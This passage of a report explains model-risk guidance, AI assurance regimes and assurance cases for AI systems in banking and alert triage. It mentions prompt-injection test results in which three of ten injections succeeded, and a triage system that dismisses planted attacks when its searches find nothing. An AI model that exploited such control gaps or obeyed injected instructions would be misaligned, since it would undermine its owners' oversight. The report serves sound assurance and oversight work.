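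When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The same principles still apply, and the bank or an outside party should validate the product. A bank that can't inspect the model can at least ask for evidence about the design and development data, then do its own outcomes analysis. The regulators also ask banks to consider risks that arise when several models have something in common, such as data or methods. A bank would face this risk if it used one language model to clear payments and a closely related one to check them.

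### How binding the guidance is

The SR 26-2 guidance is not enforceable. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

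An examiner who finds that a large bank never validated its model for detecting money laundering can't object simply because the bank departed from SR 26-2. The examiner has to connect the omission to a legal duty or an unsafe practice, and by then the bank may have missed a lot of laundering.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The most important limit for systems built on language models is footnote 3 of SR 26-2. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as running searches or releasing payments. The regulators excluded them because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management and governance.

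A bank might use a decision-tree model to score customers and a language model to close the alerts that the tree model raises. The regulators' guidance on model risk covers only the tree model, even though validators have decades of experience with statistical models and very little with language models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the issues of agentic AI themselves. Regulators have some reason to wait, because detailed guidance for today's agents could soon be out of date. But banks already use these agents, and they are free to check the agents' conceptual soundness, analyze their outcomes and monitor them without being required to.

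When the guidance came out, the OCC (2026) announced that the three regulators would publish a formal request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would only collect views before the regulators decided whether to act. According to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026), examiners were meanwhile asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

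The joint request had apparently not been issued by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request, published by the FDIC, about how examiners inspect banks' computer systems. That request covers agentic AI only as one of several new sources of risk.

By October, regulators were asking more specific questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, who approved the agents' actions and whether the bank could track and audit the agents' decisions. A bank without the kind of records described in the previous section would struggle to show that it could audit those decisions.

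### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap by issuing a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new name for AI and does not refer to machines that surpass humans. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC used AI to help prepare the framework.

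The OCC's supervisory framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance here means evidence that the controls on a system keep working, which is narrower than its meaning in accounting. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists testing, documentation, independent review and oversight of suppliers as sources of this evidence.

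Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors they weigh: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and where the system came from. Outputs that are hard to explain therefore raise a system's risk but don't rule out its use.

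Technical sophistication is not one of the factors. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to attract closer attention. The system at the caterer's bank releases such holds, and a payment may be impossible to recover once a criminal has withdrawn the money.

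Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) highlights a suggestion that banks state a system's purpose in testable terms. "Assists with payment review" would be too vague, but a tester could check "May clear payments of up to €10,000 to payees on the approved list, and must escalate all others." If the system clears a payment of €12,000, the OCC's examiners may treat that as a control failure even if the payment was harmless. This check is useful for an opaque system because it needs neither a reference answer nor an explanation.

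The OCC also warns that the usual practice of validating a model at one point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs or its supplier keeps changing it. It suggests testing for invented facts, hostile inputs and different answers to similar prompts. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework gives no sample sizes, although measuring rare events requires very large samples.

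Much of the framework concerns access to suppliers' systems. It encourages banks to consider whether they can see what a supplier's agents do, whether the contract requires the supplier to tell them when a model changes, and whether they may test, restrict or stop the product. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also recommends audit rights and enough records to reconstruct significant actions. A bank has the most bargaining power to obtain these rights before it signs the contract. Without these rights, its validators may not know when to repeat their tests.

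The framework creates no duties. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the sixteen components. Mayer Brown notes that most of the wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. For example, the OCC says higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation, but doesn't say how independent or how much. Two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same triage system, so the framework does not supply reliable criteria by the IAASB's definition.

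State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state supervisors' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

US guidance on supplier risk may become lighter. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace 2023 guidance that regulators think banks applied too broadly. Banks would match their checks to the risk of each supplier and could accept some remaining risk. This could free validators to concentrate on the supplier of a payment-clearing agent rather than on low-risk suppliers such as office cleaners. The change would help less if a bank underestimated the agent's risk.

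### The UK's broader definition of a model

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its five principles cover identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

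SS1/23 overlaps heavily with SR 26-2 but differs in scope. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, while the US definition requires quantitative estimates. A system that produces a verdict such as "clear this payment" could therefore count as a model under the UK definition. SS1/23 also has no equivalent of SR 26-2's footnote 3. The PRA asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on business decisions, so faulty screening rules are less likely to go unnoticed.

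In SS1/23, the PRA makes independent validation a separate principle and expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the overall framework, so it knows whom to question if nobody acts on a validator's warning. But the PRA wrote SS1/23 with statistical models in mind, and a bank that applies it to a language model still has to decide how many cases to test and what counts as a pass.

### Which uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

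The EU AI Act is binding law, but many security and compliance systems fall outside its strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if Annex III lists its use. The annex covers fields such as employment, credit, critical infrastructure and policing.

| Use of AI | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a person is creditworthy | High-risk |
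| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category |
| Monitoring customers' payments for money laundering at a bank | Not on the list as such |
| Closing alerts about attacks on an ordinary company network | Not on the list as such |
| Controlling the safety of an electricity supply | High-risk |
| Protecting that electricity supply from cyberattack, and nothing else | Not a safety component, according to the recitals |
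| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour at work | High-risk |
| Helping police judge how reliable evidence is | High-risk |

A system's purpose matters more than its technology, so the same product can be high-risk in one use and not in another. A tool that searches login records for stolen passwords is probably not high-risk, but using it to score employees' behavior may move it into the high-risk employment category. A fraud score could also become high-risk if a bank used it to decide who gets a loan.

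The Act also exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, as long as they don't pose a significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as behaviour or economic situation. Many tools that assess individual customers or employees profile people in this way.

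The exemptions have practical reasons behind them, since banks and network operators need to detect crime quickly and have other duties to meet. But when a fraud system blocks someone's account, that person may suffer as much as someone refused a loan. The exemption doesn't remove the person's rights under data protection law, including the right to an explanation discussed earlier, but it does free the provider from the AI Act's testing and documentation duties for high-risk systems.

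For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment itself, checking its own documentation and declaring that the system complies. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body. The Act therefore gives developers a legal reason to collect evidence, and regulators can demand to see it, but most listed systems can go on sale without independent review of that evidence.

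These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028.

### Certificates for organisations and certifiers

A company that wants outside approval can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system here is a set of policies and procedures, not software. The company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, monitor the results and correct problems. An outside certification body then audits whether it does so.

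The certificate covers the organisation within a stated scope, which readers should check. A vendor's certificate might cover the department that builds its chatbot but not the one that builds its triage product. Even if the triage department is covered, the auditors have not measured the product's miss rate. They may have confirmed that the vendor measures it, in which case a buyer can ask for the result.

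ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including some on the competence of people who audit AI management systems. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. So the accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the company, and the company examines its AI. The certifier or the accreditation body may notice if the company's tests are poor, but neither has to run the model.

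### Who checks the auditors?

Certification works best where buyers can tell good assurers from bad ones. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that they often can't. It identified a shortage of skills, assurers' lack of access to information about the systems, too little innovation in methods, and problems with the quality of assurance services. The government planned work on a code of ethics, a description of the skills assurers need, guidance on access to information, and a fund for new techniques.

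Access may be the hardest of these to fix with training or a code. Even a skilled and honest auditor can't estimate a miss rate from a vendor's slides alone. To do that, the auditor needs to choose test cases, run them on the version customers use and see every result. A company that wants a meaningful opinion should write those rights into its contract with the vendor before it hires the auditor.

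California's Assembly Bill 1405 addresses a different problem, which is that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The bill would mainly create a public register of auditors enrolled with a state agency, and a way for people to report misconduct. Buyers could check whether an auditor is enrolled. The register would make auditors easier to identify and hold responsible, and make it harder for frauds to reappear under a new name. But auditors wouldn't have to pass an exam to enrol, so enrolment wouldn't show that they can test a language model.

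### Evidence produced by machines

An auditor's access to evidence can also improve if software produces it. FedRAMP is the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. It traditionally relied on long written descriptions of controls and periodic reviews by independent assessors. Under its newer approach, FedRAMP 20x, providers show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, using automated checks and machine-readable results where possible.

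As evidence of multi-factor authentication, a provider might once have supplied a policy and a few screenshots. Under the newer approach, a program could query the settings of every administrator account each day and save the result. If five of 2,000 accounts lack a second factor, an auditor who checks 25 at random has only about a 6% chance of finding even one. The program finds all five each day until someone fixes them.

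The assessor then inspects the program instead of the accounts. They check whether it queries every account, including those in systems the company recently bought, and whether it reports an account as compliant when the query fails. An assessor can test the program by creating an account without a second factor and seeing whether the program reports it. The company could also edit the results before the assessor sees them, so the assessor needs to run the query independently or receive the output directly.

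This kind of evidence works better for exact controls than for judgements. A program can count accounts, but it can't establish that a language model was right to dismiss an alert. The program can still show that the approved version was running and that the company carried out its planned tests, which leaves the assessor more time to reopen closed cases.

### The Delve allegations

A dispute over the compliance company Delve shows why auditors must be independent, not just well informed. In March 2026, accusers said that 493 of 494 leaked security reports connected with Delve were nearly identical, and that someone had written the conclusions before the audits. Delve denied the allegations, which are not findings of a court or regulator.

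Similar wording alone would not prove an audit was fake. Auditors reuse standard text to describe their duties and methods, and two small software companies on the same cloud service may have nearly the same controls. The parts to compare are those that should differ, such as the descriptions of each company's systems and the records the auditor sampled and faults they found.

A simple calculation can show when a set of audit reports contains suspiciously few failures. Suppose an auditor tests 50 controls at each of 100 companies, and each control has an independent 1% chance of failing. About 40 of the 100 reports should then include at least one failure. If none does, either the companies are unusually good or the auditor isn't finding the failures. The calculation can't show which explanation is right, but it gives a regulator or a large customer a reason to repeat some of the tests.

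The allegation about timing is more serious, because evidence that arrives after a conclusion can't have supported it. Investigators can check the timing if they have dated drafts and dated evidence. A draft written in advance is harmless if it is only a template with the results left blank. If it already states that every control works, the auditor has to show that contrary evidence would have changed it.

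If the allegations were true, the failure would lie in the evidence and the auditors' independence, not in how well an AI model reasons. A better model would only have produced more fluent reports. So a buyer who receives a security report should find out who chose the auditor, who wrote the conclusions and whether the auditor tested anything directly.

### Companies that rely on AI for compliance

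A company can't pass its legal duties to an AI agent. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company Purolea a warning letter over its reliance on AI agents. Such a letter is a formal notice that the FDA believes a company has broken its rules, and the company can respond with corrections or dispute the claims.

The FDA addressed the letter to Purolea, which had the legal duty to comply. US bank regulators likewise leave banks responsible for systems that the regulators' model guidance excludes, and the IAASB holds an auditor responsible for the conclusion whatever tools the auditor used. A supplier may have to compensate its customer under their contract, but the customer still has to answer to the regulator. Before relying on an agent's advice that a procedure meets the rules, the company therefore needs someone who knows the rules well enough to notice what the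 agent has left out.

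## How is the evidence combined into an argument for relying on the system?

A company that is accountable for its triage system may have results from planted attacks, a change log, daily alert counts and a record of what its reviewers caught. To show why this evidence justifies relying on the system, the company can write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. The company splits the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, then attaches the evidence. It also records defeaters, reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

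### Origins in safety engineering

Engineers first wrote such arguments about physical dangers and called them safety cases. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces them to the safety rules that the UK government introduced after the Windscale nuclear accident in the late 1950s. In the 1990s, researchers developed notations for drawing the arguments as diagrams. The most widely used is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram shows how the claim is split into smaller ones, and a circle holds evidence. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished part.

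Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter version of the traditional case in *Assurance 2.0*. The smaller claims should guarantee that the main claim is true wherever possible, whereas in a traditional case they may only suggest it. This guarantee usually requires an extra "side claim" that the list of smaller claims is complete.

Assurance 2.0 distinguishes two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, for example because testers produced 60 planted attacks by making small changes to one script. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a real attack among the closed alerts. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts cannot be resolved, but the company must have examined and accepted them.

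### A case for the invented company

The invented company wants its system to close about 12,000 low-severity alerts a month. Its main claim is that the system may close low-severity alerts without human review for the next 90 days. The detection rules set the severity, so the triage system cannot expand the set of alerts it may close. Because the claim expires, the company has to look at the evidence again.

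| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** every low-severity alert reaches the system | Daily counts from both programs, and a test event on every server | Nobody added a new server to the test | Holds, because the test now uses the live list of servers |
| **Miss rate:** the system misses at most 5% of each of 20 types of attack | 117 planted attacks of each type, all escalated | An intruder uses a type that is not on the list | Holds, with an accepted doubt |
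| **Missing evidence:** the system escalates an alert if its searches find nothing else | 60 planted attacks with the related logs hidden | The system treats an empty search as a sign of harmless activity | **Fails:** it dismissed 21 of the 60 |
| **Change control:** nobody changes the model, prompt or rules without a retest | A change log, with test results for each change | The supplier updates the model without notice | Holds, because the system stops closing alerts if hourly checks detect a change |
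| **Fallback:** staff can take over if the system stops | A drill with the system switched off for a day | The drill took place on a quiet day | Holds, because staff repeated it on a busy day |

Four of the five subclaims hold, but the fifth has an unresolved defeater, meaning a reason to doubt it that has not been answered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it, so the main claim is unsupported too. The company can repair the system and test it again, or argue for a more limited use of it.

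It decides to make a weaker claim, that the system may close a low-severity alert only if at least one search found a record other than the alert itself. An ordinary program can enforce this by reading the search results, so enforcement does not depend on the model's judgement. If one in six of the 12,000 closures fails the condition, the system closes 10,000 alerts a month and staff review the other 2,000, which takes about 330 hours.

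The planted-attack results still hold under the narrower claim, because the new program can only turn dismissals into escalations. But the extra escalations give staff more work, so the company has to repeat the fallback drill. The new condition also has a defeater, since a search may find records unrelated to the attack. The company could test for this by hiding the relevant logs again but leaving unrelated ones in place.

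A critic could also challenge the side claim that these five subclaims are enough, because an intruder who knows the policy could use only methods that trigger low-severity rules. The company might respond by adding a sixth subclaim that several low-severity alerts about the same machine always go to a person.

### Choosing evidence that could have come out differently

Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, *P*(*e*|*c*), with the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, *P*(*e*|¬*c*):

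(*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|¬*c*)) / (*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|¬*c*)).

A score near 1 strongly supports the claim, a score near 0 gives it almost no support, and a negative score counts against it. By this measure, planted attacks can provide much stronger evidence than the random checks they were compared with earlier. Suppose one system misses 1% of attacks and another misses 10%. If 300 random checks are drawn from the company's full stream of alerts, all of them will be clean 99.7% of the time with the better system and 96.7% of the time with the worse one, so a clean result scores only 0.015. The better system catches all of 60 planted attacks 55% of the time and the worse one 0.2% of the time, so catching all 60 scores 0.99.

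Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high instead of exact scores. Even rough grading can reveal a badly worded claim. In one example, an analyst writes that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass that many if failures don't count, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row and no other failures. The triage company should likewise report how many attacks its testers planted in total.

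### Does writing a case encourage confirmation bias?

People who write an assurance case set out to show that a system is acceptable, so they may overlook evidence that it isn't. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson raised this objection and argued that developers should try to show when a system becomes unsafe.

Assurance 2.0 adopts much of her remedy by requiring a search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. This is easier than arguing that the claim is true, since one strong defeater is enough. However, a team that works entirely alone may raise irrelevant objections, and in 2020 the usefulness of countercases was still untested.

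Authors can also fill a case with weak doubts that they know they can answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each doubt matters, what it assumes and how much harm it could do. This record is especially important when the author dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can use it to check the reasoning.

Simple scores make the problem of padding worse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The company's original case would score four out of five. If its author added 15 trivial defeaters and resolved them all, the score would rise to 19 out of 20, even though the system would still dismiss attacks when its searches found nothing.

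### Can confidence in the parts produce a trustworthy number?

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a main claim from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them by changing the original examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 could give implausible results.

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested multiplying together the confidence in each independent subclaim. Five subclaims at 95% would give 77%, and 25 would give only 28%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend this method for general use, because the result falls as a case grows and depends little on how the argument works.

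For example, suppose planted attacks and a review of past incidents both support the miss-rate subclaim, and the company has 90% confidence in each. Multiplying the two gives 81%, so adding a second source of supporting evidence lowers confidence in the subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas depending on whether subclaims cover different situations or examine the same situation in different ways. They argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they still put logic and the search for defeaters first.

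Some people want a numerical estimate because words can be interpreted differently. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns. In the triage case, a number could help the company decide where to spend its next month of testing, but it should not override the failed subclaim.

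### Long cases and superficial reviews

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to find the argument in this material, and some end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning.

A narrow claim helps because the argument can fit on one page, with links to the evidence. It also helps if people need the case to do their work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a case should influence the design of a system and support decisions throughout its life. At the triage company, the program that lets the system close alerts could stop when the 90 days expire or when someone marks a subclaim as failed. Staff would then have to open the case to restart the program.

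### Do assurance cases find faults?

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases are effective. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in *Safety Cases* that the main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They also dismiss reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. No controlled experiment appears to have compared how many faults teams find with and without an assurance case.

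Most other safety activities lack such evidence too. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives two reasons it is hard to collect: the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and organisations write the cases in very different ways.

Alert triage would be easier to study than nuclear safety. Researchers could give several teams the same triage system with ten deliberate faults, ask half the teams to write an assurance case and the rest to spend the same time on ordinary testing, and count the faults each team found. Until someone does this, the company can't assume that writing a case makes its system safer, and the best reason to write one is that it lets an outsider see which evidence supports which permission.

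### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They gave four published cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked each model to check whether each argument was understandable, well formed, complete and convincing. With three styles of instruction and five runs each, they collected 960 reviews.

The models found some real problems. In a case about a painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a claim about preventing overdoses that had no supporting evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same claim, but also wrongly flagged a second claim with the same label that did have evidence. All four models invented some details and missed some of the unfinished claims.

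The models also rated the quality of each case, and their ratings agreed no better than chance. Kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of 12 comparisons.

One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best when its instructions included detailed steps and an example. It averaged 1.2 for informativeness and 1.9 for coherence, but a weaker 2.7 for usefulness. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

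These scores do not measure the share of faults the models would find, because the study had no reference list of faults. A co-author assigned the scores, so the evaluation was not independent. Newer models may do better, but a company would need to test them by removing evidence from a sound case and counting how often the models detect the gap. An ordinary program can find every claim with no evidence attached, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming for more demanding checks.

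Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing them makes engineers understand their system better, and that this benefit could disappear if a model did the writing.

### TAIP and the weighted average

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a way to automatically update the case for relying on an AI system. A company breaks a policy into claims, objectives and risks, then links each risk to tests that report success or failure. Software calculates the share of successes, takes a weighted average at each level, and compares each average with a minimum the company chose beforehand. It can repeat this whenever new results arrive.

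In the example, a fictitious firm gives its staff the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent that answers questions about company policy. The main claim is that both tools protect data and resist manipulation.

| Part of the claim | Weight | Score | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | 60% | 85% | 80% | Pass |
| Resisting manipulation | 40% | 77% | 80% | Fail |
| Whole claim | – | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

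The second part failed mainly because three out of ten prompt injections succeeded. A prompt injection is a hidden or hostile instruction meant to trick a model into disobeying its owner. The firm's overall result was still green because good data protection made up for this weakness. If every data-protection test had scored 100%, the whole claim would have passed even if eight out of ten injections had succeeded.

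An intruder can exploit the failed part even if the average score is good. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, that failure would leave the main claim unsupported, and the firm would have to repair the agent or restrict its use. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can dilute local failures, but they reply that the software checks each part separately, reports the failure and requires the firm to fix it. This works only if managers read the reported failures as well as the overall "green" rating.

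The score also doesn't show how few tests it is based on. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate of such injections could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. TAIP treats the rate as exactly 30%, and it uses the test results without checking that the tests are sound.

Nobody outside the project appears to have tested TAIP. Lupo and colleagues rated it against 13 existing frameworks on a scale they designed, and only TAIP reached the level they consider necessary for continuous assurance. They acknowledge the risk of bias. The triage company could still adopt the automatic updates and replace the average with a stricter rule: suspend a permission whenever a subclaim it depends on fails.
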